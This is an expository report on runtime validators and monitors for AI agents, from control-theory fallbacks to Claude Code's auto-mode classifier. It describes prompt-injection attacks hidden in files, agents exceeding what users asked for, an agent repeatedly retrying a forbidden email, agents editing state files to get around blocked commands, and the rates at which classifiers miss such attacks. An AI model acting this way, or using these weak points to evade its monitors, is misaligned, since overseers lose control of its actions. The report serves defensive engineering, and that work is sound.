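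Agent systems more often return an error message and let the model try another approach. PCAS attaches a suggestion to its refusals, such as registering before using a medical database. The suggestion makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the test with the merger plans, which used a different PCAS policy, the agent kept trying to send the forbidden email, and PCAS blocked all eight attempts.

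### Instructions that resist translation

Many developers leave their rules in the prompt, in ordinary language. Claude Code reads such instructions from a CLAUDE.md file. It also has built-in controls that can block a command, require the user's approval, or limit access to files and websites. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used 481 public CLAUDE.md files collected in August 2026 to examine how often the written instructions and the built-in controls correspond.

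A program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules and found a matching built-in control for 144, or 16.6%. Yan warns that this figure is too high. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages, and their agreed labels supported only about 35% of the model's matches, which reduces the 144 to about 50. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules, which raises the total from 870 to roughly 1,160. Yan's main estimate is therefore that about 4.4% of the security rules have a matching built-in control, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

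The result depends on what counts as a match. Under a looser standard, which accepts a control that can target the right command or file even if it doesn't cover the whole rule, the labels from one of the practitioners gave a match rate of 14.3%. The files are not a random sample, and the extraction program found only about two-thirds of the security rules in them. Yan also counted only controls that need no programming, so a rule without a match may still be enforceable through a hook or a separate scanner. Yan found that developers who write a security rule in one of these files usually get no automatic enforcement, and the file contains no warning of this.

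The model's mistakes show which rules are hard to translate into controls. It tended to count a rule as enforceable whenever a control could block a command or file the rule mentioned, even if the control could not express the rest of the rule. For example, one rule permits publishing a software package only as part of a release. A control can always block the publishing command or always ask the user, but it cannot detect whether a release is under way.

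Other rules concern content. A control can block access to a particular file, but enforcing "never commit secrets" requires something that can read the changes and recognise a password. Some rules depend on the meaning of an operation or the state of another system, such as a rule that a team of agents can be deleted only after all its members have shut down. Others restrict where data may go. One developer wanted only calls to language models to leave the network, which a list of permitted websites cannot express.

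Better tools could enforce many of these. A scanner can search for passwords, a gate can query the state of the other system, and PCAS or the kernel labels in ActPlane can follow data from one step to the next. Words that call for judgement are harder to turn into checks. *AgentSpec* gives the example of a household robot that must not throw valuable things into the bin. A language model can turn this rule into code, perhaps as a list of valuable objects. The code will apply the list consistently, but if the list contains only jewellery and electronics, it will always misclassify a child's drawing. Words such as "unfair" cause the same difficulty in formalised ethical rules.

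A validator can also use a classifier to supply an uncertain fact, such as whether a file is confidential, and then apply exact rules to the result. Normally it treats any probability above a threshold as "yes" and discards the probability itself. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching probabilities to the facts and carrying them through the Datalog rules. Suppose an email draws on two files, each with a 30% chance of being confidential. With a threshold of 50%, both files count as not confidential. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one file is confidential is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The calculation is exact, but the verdict now depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are.

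### When a rule is missing

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appears to be an error because of its price or size or because it duplicates another order. The price and size checks may apply to each order or to a series of orders over a short period. The broker must keep direct control of these checks and cannot leave them to the customer placing the orders.

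On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software that involved no AI. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. On the eighth, orders meant for the new code activated an obsolete function that split a customer's order into smaller ones. The function should have stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but after an earlier software change it no longer received the count of completed shares, so it kept sending orders. The system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

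Knight had controls at earlier points in its systems, but too few between the faulty servers and the market. According to the SEC, the firm had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the servers with those that had entered. A rule blocking any order that took the total above the customer's request would have caught the fault at the first excess order. A limit on the size of each order would probably have missed it, because the function sent small orders and only their sum was wrong, as with the third payment in the table.

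Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. The limit could have contained the loss, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Instead, the firm relied on staff to watch its positions and intervene. By the end, it held about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

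## Comparing a decision with a known-good baseline

The rule that would have stopped Knight Capital's faulty servers compares outgoing orders with the customer's request, which the firm already trusted. A trusted reference like this is a *known-good baseline*. It helps most when nobody can list every condition that makes a decision bad. The baseline may be a fallback action that engineers have verified, an answer from a separate system, or a record of how the system normally behaves. The validator can check a decision against it without knowing how the AI reached that decision, but the check can be no better than the baseline.

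### A verified fallback

Engineers usually can't prove that a learned controller will drive a car safely, but they can prove a good deal about braking in a straight line. In the *Simplex architecture*, the unproven controller drives, and a simple, verified one takes over when necessary. Aerospace engineers call this family of designs *run time assurance*. The unproven controller can equally be a person, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

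To decide when to take over, the validator needs two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety condition. For a car approaching an obstacle, that is every state in which it has not yet hit the obstacle. The smaller *safe set* contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the constraint set from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

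A car moving at *v* metres per second that can brake at *a* m/s² needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. If the obstacle is *d* metres away and does not move, the car is in the safe set when

*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) gives a compact form of the switching rule. At each check, the validator predicts the state that the proposed command would produce by the next check. If that state is in the safe set, the gate passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, the gate sends the fallback command, which is a modify verdict.

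For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. The validator checks every 0.2 seconds, during which the car covers 6 m. At each check, the AI proposes holding the speed.

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance at the next check | At least 75 m? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 m | 86 m | Yes | Allow |
| 86 m | 80 m | Yes | Allow |
| 80 m | 74 m | No | Brake instead |

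At 80 m, full braking would still stop the car with 5 m to spare. The gate has to act now because one more interval would leave the car a metre less than it needs to stop. The gate's decision also depends on the command. If the AI had proposed braking gently at 2 m/s², the gate would have allowed it, because at the next check the car would be 74.04 m away, moving at 29.6 m/s and needing 73.0 m to stop.

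A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, whatever the AI proposes. The validator allows only commands that lead to a state in the safe set. The fallback command also leads to such a state, because the set contains only states from which the fallback works. This reasoning does not depend on how the AI works, so engineers have to verify the fallback, the prediction and the switch, but they need not repeat that work when a larger model replaces the old one.

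The argument relies on the model of the car. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² instead of 6. The car then needs 90 m to stop, but the gate still starts braking only 80 m from the obstacle, so the car hits it at 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when a real system departs far enough from its model.

A designer can instead assume the worst. If the validator assumes 4 m/s², it requires 112.5 m and will be right on most wet roads, but it will take control 37.5 m too early on every dry one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce such early takeovers. They calculate in advance the regions from which a backup controller can recover under many conditions. While the system runs, the validator uses the region that fits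 the current conditions, much as a car could use 75 m on a dry road and 112.5 m on a wet one. It can also choose between several backup controllers.

Jäger and colleagues tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a real wheeled robot that followed a path using a controller trained by imitation. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and that the switching check took 0.028 milliseconds on average. But following a path involves only two variables, the robot's distance from the path and the error in its heading, and safe regions become much harder to calculate as the number of variables grows.

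### Automatic recovery in the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot's instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had been on these jets for less than two years.

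Auto GCAS predicts the path a fighter aircraft would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with stored terrain data, because no short formula describes the aircraft's safe set over mountains. When that path, with a buffer added, meets the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16 it always performs the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre beforehand and pilots recognise it from their training, though a tailored one might sometimes lose less height.

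The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It must also stay off when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

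The ranking reflects the harm false positives can do. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the recovery could start, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery counts as free of nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed, because a pilot who was awake would already have pulled up by then.

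The tradeoff is some false negatives. For example, Auto GCAS does not help a pilot who passes out on a landing approach. Its record also supports the design of the gate more than it supports any claim about AI controllers, because Auto GCAS overrides human pilots, and AI controllers may fail more often and in stranger ways.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Full braking is a crude response to a command that was only slightly wrong. A *safety filter* looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Write *u* for the command the filter sends, *u*<sub>des</sub> for the one the AI proposed, and *h* for the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the form that Ravaioli and colleagues use, the filter

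minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

where α is a function that grows with *h* and equals zero when *h* does. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Suppose an obstacle first appears 90 m ahead while the car is moving at 30 m/s. The stopping distance is 75 m, so the margin is 15 m. The simplest choice of α lets the margin shrink each second by no more than its current size, which here means at most 15 m/s. Holding speed would shrink the margin at 30 m/s, and each m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 5 m/s. The filter therefore changes "hold speed" to "brake at 3 m/s²". The switching gate would have let the car hold its speed, because the obstacle would still be 84 m away at the next check.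 The filter therefore brakes earlier than the switching gate, but much more gently.

The Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can upload code to control a swarm of small robots over the internet, uses this type of filter. Verifying each visitor's program in advance would be prohibitively hard, so the operators treat the code as a black box and adjust its commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions. This keeps the experiment close to what the visitor intended.

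Hobbs and colleagues and Jäger and colleagues disagree about whether filters prevent *chatter*, a rapid flicking between commands. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter to switching designs and recommend filters as the cure. Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both may be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory still receives noisy measurements. Jäger and colleagues also point out that a filter's search may find no command that satisfies every constraint, or may not finish in time, so a filter can still need a fallback.

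A filter that replaces a command with the nearest permitted one works for commands that vary continuously, such as braking force, but not for a command like "delete the branch", which has no slightly weaker version. Even when a decision contains a number, the nearest permitted number can be wrong. If an agent proposes to pay a $700 invoice and the limit is $500, paying $500 would leave the supplier with an unexplained part-payment, so it is better to block the payment and ask someone.

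### When there is no safe fallback

The right fallback depends on the system. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight but can circle, and a spacecraft can coast in an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbour. For a software agent, the obvious fallback is to do nothing, which usually works for a single deletion or payment.

Stopping fails as a baseline when the system is already partway through a task. If an agent has moved half of a firm's customer records to a new database, stopping leaves the records split between two places. Halting Knight Capital's servers after ten minutes would have prevented further losses, but the firm would still have held the shares it had bought by mistake. Such a system left the safe set some steps earlier, so the validator should have tested the first step of the move instead of waiting for a bad one. To do that, the validator would need a verified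 way to finish or reverse the work from every intermediate point.

Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, and the manoeuvre that avoids one may cause the other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental design that keeps the recovery functions separate and deals with the most critical danger first. This design is easier to verify piece by piece, but the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary while avoiding the ground. A single system that considers both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but it requires much more money and time.

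The fallback can come from an unproven source, such as a neural network, as long as the validator simulates the proposed recovery plan and confirms that it ends in a safe state. If the network's next plan fails the test, the system follows the last one that passed. This provides a fallback in more situations, but it makes safety depend more on the simulation, whose errors grow with the length of the plan.

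### An independent answer

When no action is known to be safe, a second system can compute the answer again, and the validator can compare the two results. The simplest way is to run the same program on several computers. These *replicas* can expose a failing memory chip, but a mistake in the program appears in every copy. The validator can instead use a *reference implementation*, a different program, usually simpler and slower, that people have reason to trust. For example, a validator for the payment agent could add up the lines of an invoice and compare the total with the agent's proposed payment, which would catch arithmetic errors but little else.

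If no single implementation deserves that much trust, engineers can build several and take the majority answer. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification. Suppose each of three versions answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two versions are, which has probability

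3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If three versions err independently and each is wrong with probability *p* = 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Suppose instead that all three fail together on 4% of the questions, perhaps because the specification is ambiguous there, and that their other errors remain independent. Each version is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding more versions with the same weakness cannot bring that figure below 4%. The same arithmetic applies when several validators vote on one decision, as in some telecom networks.

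In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independent errors would produce. On two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once. Students who worked separately still made mistakes on the same hard inputs. The experiment covers only one problem, but it shows that multiplying the error rates together overstates how reliable voting is, though voting may still be useful.

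Language models are more likely than those students to share mistakes, because their developers train them on much the same text. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The exact percentages may not carry over to agents, because newer models have replaced the ones in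 both papers and answering exam questions is different from taking actions.

A hypothetical example shows how such overlap affects a gate. A model gets 10% of its decisions wrong, a second model answers the same questions, and the gate blocks a decision whenever the two disagree. If the second model is also wrong on half of the first one's mistakes, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 3% of all decisions are wrong and still pass, so the validator's false negative rate is 30%. If the second model were wrong 10% of the time independently of the first, and their answers matched in a third of the cases where both were wrong, only 0.33% of all decisions would be wrong and pass.

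Using a model from another developer helps somewhat, but using different information may help more. Two models that read the same forged invoice will both approve it. A validator that looks up the supplier's bank account in the firm's own records might detect the forgery, even if it is much less capable than either model.

### A record of normal behaviour

Many decisions have neither a verified fallback nor a single right answer, but most systems have a record of past decisions. A validator can use that record to give each new decision an *anomaly score*, which is higher the more unusual the decision is, and block those that score too high. For payments, the score might combine the amount, the time of day and how often the firm has paid that supplier.

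A raw score of, say, 7.3 means nothing by itself, so the designer has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), converts the score into a rank among past cases. The designer sets aside *n* ordinary past decisions, the calibration cases, and scores each of them. The *conformal p-value* of a new decision is

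*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

With 999 past cases, of which 4 score at least as high as the new one, *p* = 5/1,000 = 0.005.

The calculation needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the new decision and the 999 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. If that holds, an ordinary new decision is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and its chance of landing in the top five is at most 0.5%. A gate that blocks whenever *p* is 0.005 or less will then have a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, however crude the score is and however the data are distributed.

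That figure is an average over all the records the designer might have collected. For any one record of 999 cases, the true rate could easily be 0.3% or 0.7%. The number of cases also limits how strict the gate can be, because *p* can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 past cases, however unusual the decision.

The guarantee doesn't cover false negatives. A randomly generated score would satisfy it but be useless for detection. The value *p* is also not the probability that a decision is harmful. A firm's first payment to a new supplier is unusual but probably fine. The loan refusal after parental leave, which the bank's policy required, would look normal because the bank has refused many such applicants before.

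### When normal behaviour changes

Exchangeability fails when new payments follow a different pattern from past ones. Suppose the past payments all lie between $50 and $500, the score is simply the amount, and the firm signs up a supplier who bills $600 a month. Every bill from this supplier gets the lowest possible value, 0.001, and the gate blocks it. The false positive rate for this supplier is therefore 100% instead of the guaranteed 0.5%.

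A fixed record of past decisions produces more and more false alarms as the system's behaviour changes, so designers usually keep updating it. However, comparing decisions only with recent ones can miss gradual changes. If an agent's payments rise by 5% a week and the record contains only recent weeks, no payment looks unusual, yet after a year the payments are more than twelve times as large. A designer can compare decisions with both a fixed and an updated record, and ask a person to review any payment that is normal by recent standards but not by those of a year ago.

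The record can also contain bad cases from the start. Suppose the four extreme payments among the 999 were thefts that nobody noticed, and the gate blocks any payment with a value of 0.002 or less. A fifth theft of the same size gets a value of 0.005 and goes through. Without the four earlier thefts in the record, its value would be 1/996, about 0.001, and the gate would block it. Each undetected theft makes the next one easier, and an attacker who knows this can plant unusual but harmless cases first.

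### Keeping bad cases out of the record

*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) studies this problem in web applications. Broken object-level authorization is a flaw that lets a logged-in user receive someone else's document by changing the document number in a request. The request otherwise looks normal. The paper's validator sits in front of the application and has no access to its list of owners, so it must learn from traffic who may do what to which document.

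The application may be failing to check permissions, so a successful request doesn't prove that the access was permitted. If the validator treated every successful request as evidence of permission, an attacker who read a document once would cause it to classify that access as normal.

Lin and colleagues therefore treat a successful request as a claim that needs independent support. Support can come from a record that the user created the document, or from the document's appearance in a list that the application restricts to that user's own files. Until enough independent evidence arrives, the validator keeps the request in *quarantine*, where it stays on file but adds nothing to the case for permission. The request keeps its original date when it leaves quarantine, so old evidence never looks new.

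Each piece of evidence gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Evidence with a common origin, such as ten mentions of a document in a single response, counts once, at its highest weight. The validator then combines the separate origins:

support = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)…

The prototype counts an access as confirmed when support reaches 0.75 and at least two origins have a weight of 0.6 or more. Two origins at 0.6 give support of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is enough. One origin at 0.9 exceeds 0.75 but isn't enough, because no independent origin backs it up. The rule on shared origins addresses a danger also found in N-version voting, that several agreeing sources may really be one.

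The design also handles drift. Support for an access weakens with age, and the access expires if no new evidence refreshes it. If the application withdraws a permission, later successful requests cannot restore it. The validator also records where each piece of evidence came from, so it can undo mistakes. If a list that seemed private turns out to be public, the validator deletes that list's contribution and recalculates every access that relied on it.

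The test used 64,400 simulated requests, 11,600 of them unauthorised. The simulated application granted every request, so success carried no information.

| Method | Unauthorised accesses learned as normal | Unauthorised requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat success as permission | 100% | 32.75% | 3.83% |
| Full method without the rule on shared origins | 100% | 55.17% | 10.64% |
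| Full method without quarantine | 100% | 55.17% | 14.87% |
| Full method | 0% | 100% | 33.65% |

Removing either safeguard let every unauthorised access into the record, so the validator needed both in this test. The full method's perfect scores deserve less weight because the simulator never produced misleading evidence from a second origin. The test therefore left out an attacker who could, for instance, get a stolen document to appear in their own list. Lin and colleagues present the results as a controlled test of the mechanism, with no real applications or traffic.

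The drawback is that the validator marks a third of legitimate requests as untrusted, mostly because they lack two independent origins. That share depends on the mix of evidence Lin and colleagues chose for their simulation, and a real application might have a different mix.

"Flagged" also covers two verdicts, blocked and sent for review. The full method sent 43.74% of all requests for review and blocked 1.86%, or about 1,200. Even if every blocked request was unauthorised, the method blocked only roughly one in ten of the 11,600 unauthorised requests. In its initial monitoring configuration, the prototype passes requests marked for review to the application with only a warning attached. To stop the other nine-tenths of unauthorised requests, an operator would have to hold more than four in ten of all requests until a person or another check had dealt with them.

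## Learned validators and how they compare with rules

A rule needs an exact condition, and a comparison needs a trusted reference. The request "clean up old branches" provides neither, because "old" depends on what the user meant. But a colleague who saw the agent's delete command would probably say it goes too far. A *learned validator* tries to automate this kind of judgement using a trained model, which may be a small one trained for the job or a general language model with written instructions.

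Auto mode, which became available in Claude Code in March 2026, is one of the best-documented learned validators. Anthropic built it for users who were tired of approving commands one by one and were turning off approval prompts altogether.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Most actions never reach the model. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, are on a fixed allowlist and run at once. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them through version control. Users can add narrow rules, for instance to allow a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.

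Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to the validator, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and it works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it receives the same input again, with only the last instruction changed to ask it to reason carefully before deciding.

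The model's instructions contain more than twenty plain-language rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs, searching for usable passwords and pushing changes past a required review. The model checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then considers what the user asked for. It has to judge an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model is supposed to evaluate the script, which it can see because its input includes the earlier call that wrote it.

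When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

Auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and all tool outputs.

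Anthropic removes the agent's prose because its justification for a bad action could also persuade the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never receives that text, but it does receive the command that sends the passwords and can detect that the user never asked for this.

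The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic tried other combinations before choosing this one. With the prose and tool results included, the classifier was worse at detecting overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's own account influenced it. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had clearly asked for.

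The same problem of authority arises when one agent hands part of a task to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, so everything would look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the handover while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent reports back, but then it only adds a warning.

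### Anthropic's accuracy figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its employees, overeager actions from real sessions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (n = 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Artificial leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

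The second stage allows about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the first stage would have blocked. It also allows some harmful ones, so the false negative rate more than doubles.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a model may also find harder to detect.

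In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but advises against using it in place of careful human review on important infrastructure.

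### When the user's permission is unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of auto mode in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about operating servers and software. Each prompt states a clear goal but leaves open which targets the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread, or how much risk is acceptable. In response, the agents took 253 actions that changed something. Judged against the benchmark's reference answers, auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

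This is partly because the classifier does not check every action. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the command an agent expected to use was unavailable, the agent often edited a file that records the system's state, with much the same effect. On clean-up tasks, where this happened most, auto mode missed 92.9% of harmful actions. If another program has already acted on the edited file, restoring the file from version control does not undo what that program did.

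The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than blocking three in ten at random.

Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads differ. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 calls were routine, and an ordinary request to run tests is hard to misjudge. AmPermBench contains only cases where consent is in doubt, the kind where Anthropic found most of its own misses. People can also disagree about the right answer in these cases, and a stricter or looser view of what the user permitted would change both error rates. To predict how auto mode will perform for its own staff, a team needs to know how often those staff give vague instructions about shared systems.

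### Later changes and outside tests

Anthropic has since given the classifier information on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, in addition to the state of the repository. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

More people now depend on the verdicts. In August 2026, auto mode became the default on several subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

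Anthropic arranged two outside tests and published the results itself. The first was a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and found some that got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

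Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each, using instructions hidden in material the agent would read. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. With the permission checks switched off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models still averaged only 0.09%, so auto mode had very few attacks left to block. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

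The effect of a gate is easier to see in the same test's results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automatic reviewer reduced the success rate against the model GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

Both tests used deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence about agents that overstep while trying to help. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's August account does not update the 17% figure.

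### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are then harmful, and a validator with auto mode's error rates blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is about 400. Of 483 blocks, only 83 are correct, or about 17%. (This happens to equal the false negative rate, but the two figures have nothing to do with each other.)

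| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct blocks per 100,000 actions | Wrong blocks | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The uncertainty about the 17% false negative rate has little effect on this result. If the true rate were 9% or 30%, the share of correct blocks in the middle row would be 19% or 15%. The false positive rate matters more, and halving it would raise the share to 29%. This is also why the second stage is so important, since with the first stage alone, about 1% of blocks would be correct.

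A validator can be worth using even if most of its blocks are wrong. By the inequality from the start of the report, and ignoring the check's own overhead, a validator with these rates is worth using when the average harmful action does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong block. In auto mode a wrong block normally leads to one retry, and deleting a database does far more than five times as much harm as that. The calculation changes if each block interrupts a person, who will soon learn that most of the alarms are false.

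It also means a count of blocks is poor evidence that a validator works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is effective. But even if no action were harmful, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce a block in about 10% of sessions of about 26 actions each.

### A small model trained for one question

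Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller validator, PolicyGuard-4B, in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*. It receives a written rule and the steps of an agent that operates websites, and outputs whether the steps break the rule. One such rule is "do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step".

Training raised the accuracy of the underlying model from 69.0% to 90.1%, slightly above several far larger general models. Validators trained to detect harmful content, such as the Llama Guard series, scored between 42% and 58% on the same cases and often gave nearly every case the same label. Their training to recognise content such as hate speech does not teach them about confirmation steps.

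The 90.1% needs qualification because a larger language model produced most of the labels by imitating human ones. When people checked 287 of the labels, they agreed with 89.8%. Also, 90.3% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors are missed violations. If violations are as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark, its false negative rate is about 19% and its false positive rate about 1.5%.

Wen and colleagues also used the model to check each action a web agent proposed before it took effect. When the model blocked an action, the agent had to try again. The model blocked 71.97% of the proposals that broke a rule. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. These percentages correspond to 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the improvement may amount to only three tasks.

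The gain is small partly because a task fails if a single violation gets through. If an agent proposed three violations in one task and the validator's misses were independent, the validator would block all three only about 37% of the time. A block also doesn't show the agent how to finish the task properly.

### Rules in plain language

Google offers a validator that lets companies write rules as ordinary sentences. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a language model that compares each proposed tool call with the company's policies and with the user's request. The call must pass both tests. The model interprets the policies anew for each call because nobody translates them into a formal language.

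Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (November 2026) describes a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only policy is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the official announcement, so an email containing them passes if it is addressed to the firm's controller but not if it is addressed to an outside investor. When hidden text in a planning document instructs the agent to delete some drafts, the policy does not apply, but the comparison with the user's request catches the deletion because the user never asked for it.

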